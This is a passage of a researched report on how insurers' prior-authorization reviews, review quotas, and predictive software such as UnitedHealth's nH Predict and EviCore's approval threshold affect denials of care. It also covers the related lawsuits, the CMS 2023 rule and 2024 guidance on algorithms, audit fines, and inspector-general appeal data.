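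There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how long reviews take. In July two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to UnitedHealthcare about denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. Federal inspectors had found that the company reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Hurried first reviews could explain that rate, but so could missing records that arrive with the appeal. The senators asked how many employees, contractors and physicians review such requests and how many requests come in. The answers would be enough to estimate the caseload per doctor, but none of the senators' 14 questions was about how many minutes a review takes. Advertisements for reviewers are also vague about workload. One undated posting, Hirebase's *Physician Reviewer*, is for doctors who can work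 in a "high-throughput environment" but doesn't give a number of cases.

### Which decision is quicker

Time pressure makes reviews less careful, but that alone doesn't explain why it would lead to denials. Day was sure that it did: "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." Cigna said this makes no sense, because "it would be far quicker to approve all claims". It said a denial requires a deeper look at the clinical data, a letter, and possibly a second opinion from a senior director or a call to the treating doctor. But another former Cigna medical director, speaking anonymously, agreed with Day that denying was far quicker, because the nurses had already supplied the wording to justify it.

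Both sides may be describing their own case correctly. Cigna's argument fits a doctor who writes each decision from scratch, since a denial needs reasons and an approval needs almost none. But in the cases Day's colleagues handled, a nurse had already recommended a denial and written the reasons. The doctor could agree by pasting them in, while disagreeing meant reading enough of the record to be confident that the nurse was wrong. Suppose that agreeing takes two minutes and overruling takes ten. The score credits four minutes either way, so a doctor would earn 200% for the time spent agreeing and 40% for the time spent overruling, which favours denials even if Cigna doesn't reward them directly.

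In Social Security disability cases, the complaint was that speed led to approvals rather than denials. The Social Security Administration wanted each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, a little over two per working day. BenefitsPRO's *Judges sue Social Security over case quotas* (2013) reported the judges' union's allegation that some judges awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, in order to clear cases faster. One reason, according to ABA Journal's *Posner ruling tosses Social Security judges' grievance claim*, is that nobody can appeal an approval.

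The union lost its case in the Seventh Circuit, *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin* (2015). Judge Richard Posner held that the quota did not infringe the judges' independence, since nobody contended that the agency had imposed it to get more awards. But he acknowledged evidence that the judges who decided the most cases also granted benefits more often. That could be because generous judges happen to be fast, but it is also what we would expect if the union were right.

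Review companies can also approve requests too readily. Former EviCore employees alleged in a whistleblower suit that the company automatically approved hundreds of requests a day that it should have reviewed, according to Georgetown Law's summary, *United States ex rel. SW Challenger, LLC v. eviCore Healthcare MSI, LLC*.

So reviewers in a hurry tend to choose whichever decision takes the least work, and the insurer largely determines which one that is by what it prepares in advance. Prewritten denials can have a legitimate purpose. The Senate report describes a Humana medical director revising two denial templates in 2019 to make them easier to understand and to state Medicare's criteria accurately. He called the changes "important for denial purposes". A clear letter helps the patient, but the template also reduces the work of issuing a denial. An insurer could remove this bias by having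 its nurses draft both an approval and a denial for every doubtful case.

Managers can also deliberately push doctors toward denials. In 2022, a senior CVS employee proposed a goal for how often the company forwarded requests to its doctors. The subcommittee read the boss's reply as implying that a higher denial rate among the doctors would show the process was working. A doctor who knows that has a reason to deny requests besides saving time.

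### If the recommendation comes from software

If software had written the recommendation, the doctor would still see mostly cases that would probably be denied, have about four minutes for each, and find it quicker to agree with a finished text than to dispute it. Software can draft that text at almost no cost, so more cases could arrive with the denial already written.

A program would probably make different errors from a nurse. A nurse who types the mother's name in place of the baby's gets one file wrong, while a program that misreads newborns' records may get every such file wrong. Someone comparing many cases could spot the repeated error more easily, but a doctor looking at one case could not. Doctors may also trust a program more or less than they trust a nurse. Day and her colleagues had learned to be wary of certain nurses' reports, but their experience doesn't show whether they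 would have been as wary of a program's.

Software that finds the right page in a record could also let a doctor spend the four minutes on judgment instead of searching. In April 2021 UnitedHealthcare staff told an internal committee about a tool that points the reviewing nurse or doctor to the relevant evidence. Testing had shown that it cut six to ten minutes from a review. That saving is longer than the four minutes Cigna allots, although UnitedHealthcare's figure may include nurses' time.

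The minutes of the same meeting, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained, also report early tests of another model, which sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send for review. It produced "faster handle times" and more denials. According to the minutes, the company had validated the extra denials by finding evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may well be true, in which case the reviews became quicker and more accurate. But the passage the subcommittee quotes mentions no check for evidence in the patient's favour that the faster reviews missed.

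## UnitedHealth and EviCore: software that acts before the clinician does

A medical director can deny only requests that were not approved at an earlier step. UnitedHealth Group and EviCore both use software at that step, and both say that a physician makes every denial. UnitedHealth's tool forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. EviCore's tool approves some requests at once and sends the rest to a reviewer. Either tool could increase the number of denials even if a doctor signs every one.

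### A forecast in days

Post-acute care is the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay. Patients usually receive it in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that an average stay in one cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed payment per member, so it keeps more of that payment when a patient goes home sooner.

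UnitedHealth manages much of this care through naviHealth, a company it bought in May 2020. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. NaviHealth's predictive model, nH Predict, estimates how much post-acute care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the model's database contains about six million past patients. It is less clear what makes two patients similar, and UnitedHealth has fought in court against handing over documents about the tool's design.

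One patient's report became public through a Senate hearing. The patient entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019, and nH Predict projected that the patient would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on day 17.

A forecast like that can be right on average and wrong for many patients. Suppose ten similar patients stayed an average of 16.6 days. Six might have gone home after ten days and the other four after 26 or 27. An insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off those four patients more than a week early, even though the predicted average was correct.

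Medicare's test for skilled nursing facility care is whether the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and whether, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide it. The test doesn't refer to averages. A forecast can help a family plan for the patient's return home, but it can't establish whether the patient meets the test. CMS has since told insurers that they must base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

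### How the forecast reaches the doctor

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities. About 460 handle prior authorizations and 1,500 handle patients already in a facility. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who must carry out an individualized review. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps coordinators and facilities plan ahead.

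On this account, coordinators work with the forecast and medical directors sign the denials. But coordinators decide when to stop approving a stay and refer the file to a director. If they treat day 17 as the expected end of a stay, the file will reach a director around day 17, even if the director never sees the forecast. The director may review the file carefully, but the patient still risks a denial on day 17 that could not happen then if nobody referred the file until day 25.

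Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, says that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. He takes the figure from the health news outlet STAT. The Senate staff also relied on press reports when they wrote that UnitedHealthcare had set reviewers such goals, although they had more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. No court has yet ruled on whether the target existed or how naviHealth enforced it.

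If the report is accurate, the target was very tight. One percent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. A coordinator with 50 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, would have eight or nine spare days in total. As with Cigna's time targets, allowing for a hard case would come at the expense of the others. If one patient needed an extra two weeks, others would have to leave early to make up the difference.

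### What the Senate investigation found

In October 2024 the subcommittee's majority staff published the rates at which the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied prior authorization requests for post-acute care. Insurers don't have to report these rates. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of these requests in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so regulators couldn't see the change from the overall figure they received.

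The staff also broke down the rates by type of facility. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy than skilled nursing facilities, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients for long periods.

| Denial rate, 2019 → 2022 | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
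| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS (Aetna) | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose ninefold, and the staff pointed out that 2022 was naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for the insurer. The evidence that nH Predict caused the rise is weak, because the table covers requests for admission, whereas the tool is best known for predicting when a stay should end. A company presentation from January 2022 does describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

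Humana's record also fits the theory poorly. The company had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was lower in 2022 than in 2019. The timing at UnitedHealth is also less clear than it looks, because the company says naviHealth began some of this work for its plans in July 2019, well before the year the staff emphasized. The staff called the figures troubling whether software or human discretion caused them.

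People can certainly produce more denials without a predictive model. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions for more than 100 reviewers that stressed the cost of these hospitals. The staff found no sign that software was responsible. (Most of that rise was a return from a pandemic low, and the 2022 rate was only 7% above that of 2019.)

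None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. An earlier audit by the health department's inspector general, which the subcommittee cites, found that 13% of a sample of requests denied by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019 had met Medicare's coverage rules. Denials of transfers to post-acute care were among the most likely to be wrong. Two senators on the subcommittee wrote in a letter to Humana that two newer reports from the inspector general "closely track" the 2024 findings, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

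The subcommittee also asked the insurers how many requests each reviewer handled, but it published no average review time. UnitedHealthcare's 2022 rates imply about 74,500 denials of admission, or roughly 610 a year for each of naviHealth's 122 medical directors, which is two to three per working day. The true workload must be heavier, since directors also decide continued stays, approve some cases and work for other insurers. The estimate also combines 2022 denials with a 2026 staffing figure. Still, these figures don't suggest that directors reviewed cases as quickly as doctors did under PxDx. The directors may have had time to read each file, even if they received it because of a forecast.

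In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group also discussed using machine learning to find cases likely to end in an appeal and "take action earlier". Its stated aim was to make the correct decision the first time. The Senate staff suspected that the company would concentrate on denials likely to be appealed, rather than on wrongful denials in general. If so, patients too ill or confused to appeal would be the least likely to benefit from another review.

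### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family filed a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

The plaintiffs, who now include several other patients and estates, allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to fire employees who departed from it. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate, because more than 90% of its denials were reversed on appeal. This is the source of the "90% error rate" that often appears in accounts of the case. Potter reports the complaint's claim that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals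 and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. (For Medicare Advantage as a whole he gives a much higher appeal rate of about 12%.)

Judge John Tunheim decided in February 2025 which claims could proceed. Medicare patients must normally complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the end of the process so that no patient could ever finish it. Tunheim had to take these allegations as true at that stage, and he excused the plaintiffs from the requirement because of them (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

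Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal law displaced them, including three under the insurance and consumer laws of Oregon, Minnesota and California. The Medicare Act overrides state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency. He reasoned that federal rules already govern how these plans make coverage decisions. In the Cigna case, by contrast, federal law did not override California's licensed-reviewer rule, because ERISA exempts state insurance laws. On Tunheim's reasoning, a state law requiring a clinician's review would probably not help a Medicare Advantage member.

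The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied contractual duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on care. Tunheim held that a court could compare that promise with the company's conduct without second-guessing Medicare's rules. But this promise is looser than Cigna's, which specified a medical director. A care coordinator is presumably "clinical services staff", so UnitedHealth may argue that it kept its promise even if coordinators relied heavily on the forecast.

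UnitedHealth's main defence is that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that physicians decide every denial. Its position on whether it used the tool seems to have changed. Tunheim noted that in July 2024 the company denied "any use of nH Predict". The company's February 2026 filing, however, has a section on how care coordinators use it. The earlier denial may have referred only to coverage decisions. But the company now accepts that the forecast is part of the process, and the dispute is about how much influence it has.

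UnitedHealth tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused and, on 9 March 2026, ordered the company to hand over much more, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The order covers performance reviews and pay data for coordinators and medical directors, documents from the company's internal AI review board, and the names of staff involved in denying care to 300 potential class members. Some of the records go back to January 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare how the company treated its reviewers before and after it introduced the tool. The records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it, though the public may not see them before a trial.

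As of late 2026, no court has found that nH Predict decided anyone's care. In May, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved since, because at a hearing on 1 September Elkins extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence by a month and told both sides to propose other changes (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). She also let UnitedHealth amend its answer. The plaintiffs had objected that the company was more than a year late in raising a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

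Humana faces a similar class action over its use of nH Predict, brought by the estate of Joanne Barrows and four other members of its Medicare Advantage plan. The U.S. District Court dismissed part of the case in August 2025 and let the rest continue (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025).

### EviCore's "dial"

EviCore, the Cigna subsidiary that reviews requests for other insurers, handles prior authorization for about 100 million people. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2024 that its software, which some insiders called "the dial", scores each request by its chance of approval. The software immediately approves requests that score above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. It cannot deny requests, but five former employees said that EviCore could adjust it to send more of them for review, which tends to produce more denials.

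The former employees gave 75% and 95% as examples of where the threshold might be set. Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests, of which 700 score above 95%, 200 score between 75% and 95%, and 100 score below 75%, and that reviewers would deny half of the lowest group and 15% of the middle one.

| Threshold | Approved by software | Sent to reviewers | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 900 | 100 | 50 |
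| 95% | 700 | 300 | 80 |

In this invented example, moving the threshold raises denials by 60%, even though the doctors are no stricter and a doctor has signed every denial. Some of the 30 extra denials may be correct, because the software would otherwise have approved scans that patients didn't need. But the reviewers now have three times as many files. Unless EviCore hires more reviewers, each file gets a third of the time, and a hurried reviewer may deny more than 15% of the middle group.

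EviCore has a financial reason to want more reviews. Under some of its contracts, it takes on the cost of a type of care, such as MRI scans, and keeps all or part of what it saves. Former employees said that when its savings looked too small to justify a contract, EviCore adjusted the software to send more cases to reviewers and didn't tell clients. It could also send fewer cases to reviewers when doctors or employers complained about rejections. One former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Aetna didn't directly say whether it used them, and Cigna didn't answer.

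These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, and the reporters published no record of a particular change to the threshold. The available denial rates are also inconclusive. EviCore has denied almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021, in full or in part, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But insurers hire EviCore to review requests for specialized and expensive procedures, where one would expect more denials anyway.

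Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork for doctors. It said the teams that develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers, and that EviCore monitors the results of appeals. All of this could be true and the dial could still work as the former employees described. Even if the software only approves requests, setting it to approve fewer will lead to more denials, and the reviewers don't need to know that the setting has changed.

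Internal CVS documents obtained by the Senate subcommittee show how an insurer might choose such a threshold. In 2019 CVS tested two settings of a model that could automatically approve hospital and post-acute admissions. One was meant to "maximize savings" and the other to "maximize auto-approvals". For Medicare Advantage members, the first produced a net saving of about $3.6 million and the second a net loss of more than $400,000. The difference came from "mistakes", meaning approvals of requests that CVS staff thought they should have denied. These made up 1.5% of cases at the first setting and 2.1% at the second.

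CVS's later figures help explain why such a small difference mattered. In 2022 it estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. Automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. At those averages, one approval that a reviewer would have denied cancels the savings from about 145 automatic approvals, though borderline admissions are probably cheaper than average. An insurer that sets its threshold this way will send a request to a reviewer even when approval is very likely. In the 2019 test, "mistakes" were about ten times as common for post-acute care as for hospital admissions. CVS staff then suggested automatically approving only 2% of Medicare Advantage post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% for the whole division.

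CVS told the subcommittee that it did not use these models to decide admissions between 2019 and 2022. It applied the admissions model only to skilled nursing facilities, starting in May 2023. CVS also said that its software could not issue a final denial. However, its reviewers could see its automated tools' recommendations in the file. CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read these recommendations or base their decisions on them.

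UnitedHealthcare's sorting model produced more denials in early tests. Its inputs included how often the company already denied a service and how much the company would save by approving a request without paying for a review. A service with a high denial rate would therefore presumably get more reviews, which could help keep its denial rate high.

Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily raising or lowering the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by the contracts, and doubted that a company could review requests as objectively as the law requires if it earns more by authorizing less care.

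## Medicare Advantage: the 2023 rule and the 2024 guidance

CMS has written guidance for Medicare Advantage that directly addresses software like UnitedHealth's length-of-stay forecast. These plans covered 33 million people in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). If other courts follow Judge Tunheim's reasoning, state laws on clinician review won't protect those people, and they will depend on the federal rules.

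CMS's regulation *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2024 Policy and Technical Changes* (2023) set out what a plan must consider before denying care and who must review the denial. It applied to coverage from 1 January 2024. On 6 February 2024, CMS sent plans a memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), which explains how the regulation applies to algorithms and AI.

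### The regulation, clause by clause

Section 422.101(b) requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow Medicare's coverage criteria, the conditions a patient must meet before the plan has to pay. CMS issues some of these criteria nationally, and the contractors that process Medicare claims issue others for their regions. Plans must also follow Medicare's general conditions for services such as nursing facility care.

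A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are "not fully established", according to *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. This applies when Medicare has no criteria for the service, when its criteria expressly allow coverage in cases they don't list, or when a general provision needs more detail to be applied consistently. In the last case, the plan must also show that its additions are highly likely to do patients more good than harm, counting the harm from delayed care.

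The plan's own criteria must be based on widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical research, and the plan must publish them with the evidence and its reasoning. CMS explained in the memo that this means posting them on a website anyone can read without paying. For example, a plan might want to refuse vitamin D tests to anyone without a previously documented deficiency, the reason a Cigna doctor gave Nick van Terheyden. Even if Medicare's criteria allowed such a rule, the plan would have to publish it and cite supporting research, which would be hard to find.

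Section 422.101(c) requires a plan to base each individual decision on the permitted criteria, on whether the care is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute, and on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The plan must also involve its medical director "where appropriate". A system like PxDx would have trouble meeting this test, because a pair of billing codes contains no clinical notes. But the clause does not specify how the notes must reach the person deciding, so a plan could argue that a summary by a nurse or a program is enough.

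Under section 422.566(d), if a plan expects to deny care on medical grounds, even in part, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. An older version, which PocketLaw's *Organization determinations* reproduces, asked for "sufficient medical and other expertise". The reviewer now needs expertise in the field "appropriate for the services at issue", as well as a licence and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. A plan would therefore struggle to justify using an eye surgeon to refuse stroke rehabilitation. However, the reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor or share the treating doctor's exact specialty.

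Under this clause, the licensed reviewer becomes involved only after an "initial review" has pointed to a denial. A nurse or a program can do this review. The regulation thus allows the arrangement at Cigna and naviHealth, where medical directors received files that someone else had not approved.

CMS had often heard of plans that tried to avoid this process by refusing to pay for hospital care after the patient had received it. The plans called this a "payment" review and claimed that it involved no medical decision. CMS rejected this argument in the memo. A plan that refuses payment because it considers the care unnecessary is making a coverage decision, so a qualified clinician must review the denial first. If the plan approved the care in advance, it can't later call the care unnecessary, and it can reopen the approval only for good cause or on evidence of fraud.

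The *Code of Federal Regulations* also makes each plan's medical director responsible for "ensuring the clinical accuracy" of all its medical necessity decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, so the medical director of a large plan can't do this by reading every file. But the duty makes one physician answerable for how the plan reviews cases. A committee led by the medical director must review the plan's policies every year, but its task doesn't include reviewing individual denials.

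### What CMS told plans about software

CMS wrote that plans may use algorithms and AI to assist with coverage decisions, provided that the decisions comply with all the rules above. An algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from "a larger data set instead of" the individual patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. The words "instead of" leave some room for argument, because every predictive model learns from a larger data set and most also use facts about the patient. A plan could therefore claim that its model considers both.

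CMS was stricter in its example about post-acute care. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. The patient must no longer need that level of care when coverage ends, and the plan can establish this only by reassessing the patient's condition before it sends the termination notice.

The ban on using the prediction alone is a sole-basis rule, which lets software contribute to a denial but not be the only basis for it. A plan can satisfy such a rule by adding almost any second reason. The duty to reassess is more demanding because someone has to check the patient's current condition.

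A plan can't refuse a hospital admission, or downgrade it to an "observation stay" (hospital care that Medicare treats as outpatient care), based on software alone. Medicare's main test is whether the admitting physician reasonably expected the patient to need hospital care across two midnights. A plan may question whether that expectation was reasonable but should defer to it if it was. Even if a model correctly predicts that most patients with a certain kind of chest pain go home within a day, the physician could have had good reason to expect a longer stay for one of them.

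The memo also bars plans from using AI to apply unpublished coverage criteria or to shift their published criteria over time, since those are "static and unchanging". This would rule out a model that gradually learned to refuse more back scans. The ban probably doesn't cover a setting like EviCore's "dial", which can send more requests to reviewers without changing the criteria. CMS added that plans should check a tool for bias before using it.

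These limits on software are in the memo, not the regulation. As of July 2026, the regulation's paragraphs on coverage criteria and medical necessity did not mention algorithms or AI. CMS could therefore withdraw the guidance without going through rulemaking, and a plan could argue in court that parts of it go beyond the regulation.

### One patient's stay

For example, a hospital doctor might order care in a skilled nursing facility for an 84-year-old woman who has had surgery for a broken hip. The hospital asks her plan for authorization, and software may approve the request at once. If she meets Medicare's criteria, because she needs skilled therapy every day and can realistically get it only in such a facility, the plan can't refuse the request or require her to have therapy at home instead. It may offer home therapy, but she can decline it. If the plan expects to refuse the request,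 a clinician with the right expertise must review the case first.

The plan approves the stay, and its model forecasts that it will last 17 days. A care coordinator may use this figure to plan her return home, for example by arranging for a handrail on the stairs. On day 9 she goes back to hospital with an infection and returns to the facility two days later. The plan can't require a new authorization, because she came back within three days to continue the same treatment.

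Because of the forecast, the coordinator asks on day 15 whether the stay should end. The therapist's latest notes show that the patient can walk only 20 feet with someone holding her, and that she lives alone up a flight of stairs. She still needs daily therapy in the facility, so the plan must keep paying for the stay, regardless of the model's prediction.

If the plan still sends the patient a notice ending coverage, she can use a fast appeal, in which the plan must prove that its decision is correct and explain in detail why she no longer qualifies. Material from Acentra, whose physicians review such appeals, indicates that their disagreements with notices were linked to how far patients could walk at the time of the appeal. The plan should have checked how far she could walk before it sent the notice.

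A careless review of the same patient is harder to classify. On day 15 a medical director might see only a summary stating that she is "progressing" and walking with assistance, agree within a minute that she can leave on day 17, and sign. The plan could then point to a reassessment, a reason besides the forecast, and a licensed reviewer. Whether this complies depends on what counts as reassessing a patient. CMS did not specify who must do it, whether they must see her, or how recent their information must be. The forecast would also have determined when the plan reviewed whether she could leave, which the memo allows.

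### Review time and turnaround limits

Neither the regulation nor the memo sets a minimum review time, limits how many cases a reviewer may handle, or requires a plan to keep proof that the reviewer opened the patient's record. It would be hard to argue that a one-second review met the duty to base a decision on the clinical notes, much as Judge Drozd found it hard to see a doctor's decision in PxDx's 1.2 seconds. A four-minute review is much harder to challenge, because some records can be read in that time.

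A separate 2024 regulation cut the time plans have to decide a standard prior authorization request from 14 calendar days to seven, starting in January 2026. Plans still have 72 hours to decide an expedited request, one where waiting could endanger the patient.

Most plans were already much faster than that. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found a median response time in 2025 of about one day for standard requests and ten hours for expedited ones, so the shorter limit probably affects only the slowest cases. The medians are a poor guide to how plans handle denials, because insurers approved 88% of standard requests. The median for those requests mostly reflects approvals, many of which software can issue immediately.

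### Audits and fines

CMS first checked compliance with the new rules in 2024. According to its *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, it carried out 39 audits of companies whose plans covered 87.6% of Medicare Advantage members. The agency had said in the memo that physicians would re-examine denied requests, which is a better test of a denial than checking for a signature. The auditors also checked whether plans followed Medicare's criteria, published their own criteria, and used reviewers with suitable expertise. CMS did not list the use of software among the new requirements it assessed.

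CMS concluded that plans generally followed Medicare's criteria and had appropriate physicians overseeing denials, though it warned readers not to draw conclusions from the first year. It also found that some reviewers had overlooked clinical information indicating that they should approve the care, and that a "system logic error" had caused some denials. The agency did not publish how often either happened. The reviewers may have missed the information because they were hurried or because the records were poorly organized, but in either case having a qualified reviewer did not prevent the mistake.

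The 2024 program audits led to seven fines totaling $434,652. The largest was $285,476, for Molina Healthcare, and the smallest was $5,800. *CMS Civil Monetary Penalties and Intermediate Sanctions Issued in 2025*, an analysis by the consultancy Ankura, attributes these fines to violations involving prescription drug coverage. CMS thus seems to have fined nobody in that round for wrongly denying a scan or a hospital or nursing facility stay.

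Even if it had, fines of this size would be a weak deterrent. CVS estimated in 2022 that it saved about $11,000 for each hospital admission it denied, so about 40 such denials would cover all seven fines. Centene, whose fine was $20,648, reversed 95.5% of the prior authorization denials that its Medicare Advantage members appealed in 2024.

CMS carried out fewer audits in 2025 because of a contract dispute. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that the agency's review of that year listed about $1.54 million in fines, mostly for overcharging patients and for payment errors.

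That review, CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, does report that auditors found coverage decisions made without considering all the available information about the patient. CMS advised plans to give reviewers complete records so that they don't deny necessary care "based only on abbreviated summaries of medical records". Jay Ken Iinuma said he decided cases from such summaries at Aetna. The advice applies equally to summaries written by a language model, but CMS offered it as a tip, and plans don't have to show that their reviewers read anything beyond the summary.

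### What the inspector general found

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), is still the best evidence on wrong denials before the rule. It found that 13% of a sample of prior authorization denials from 2019 were wrong. The experts who re-examined the cases also judged 18% of the payment denials wrong, according to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, which lists three main causes: plans used clinical criteria that Medicare doesn't have, they demanded unnecessary documents, and both human reviewers and computer systems made mistakes. The 2023 rule deals most directly with the first cause, by restricting plans' own criteria.

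Nobody has published a similar expert review of denials made since the rule took effect. The closest substitutes are two 2026 reports on requests made in June 2024. They cover 19 companies that together insure 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in nursing facilities. The table uses the inspector general's figures as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

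| Requests for admission, June 2024 | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

The insurers themselves reversed nearly all the appealed nursing facility denials. KFF suggests that plans may do this to protect their star ratings, and not because the first decisions were wrong. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's star rating suffers if the reviewer disagrees. But the star ratings alone can't explain a 95% reversal rate, because plans face the same risk with rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, where they upheld most of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. Plans may be more willing to defend those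 denials because these facilities cost more.

NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses the length-of-stay forecast, handled half of the nursing facility requests. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

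The other reviewers did little better than naviHealth. Since naviHealth issued a bit under 60% of the denials, the overturn rate for everyone else must have been about 92%, assuming patients appealed at similar rates. So whatever went wrong in these first reviews was not unique to one company's software.

Another finding raises doubts about whether reviewers considered each request individually. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, and 11% of requests from everyone else. The difference may have a good medical explanation, such as residents already being able to get the care where they lived, but it could also mean that reviewers treated living in a nursing home as reason enough to deny a request. The inspector general asked CMS to find out why the rates differ.

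A denial delays care even if the insurer later reverses it. An initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Many patients would have spent those days in hospital, often paying a daily charge.

### Why appeals are a poor sample

Patients or their doctors appealed 180 of every 1,000 nursing facility denials, and insurers reversed 171 of those, or 95%. The share of all denials that were wrong is unknown, because the other 820 were never appealed. It would be about 17% if all 820 were correct, and 95% if they were as weak as the appealed ones. Even 17% may be too high, because an insurer may have reversed some denials after the appeal supplied a missing document, not because the original decision was a mistake.

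Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal if the patient clearly qualifies, which raises the overturn rate. Whether a patient appeals also depends on factors unrelated to the strength of the case. For example, a patient with dementia and no family nearby may have a strong case and never appeal.

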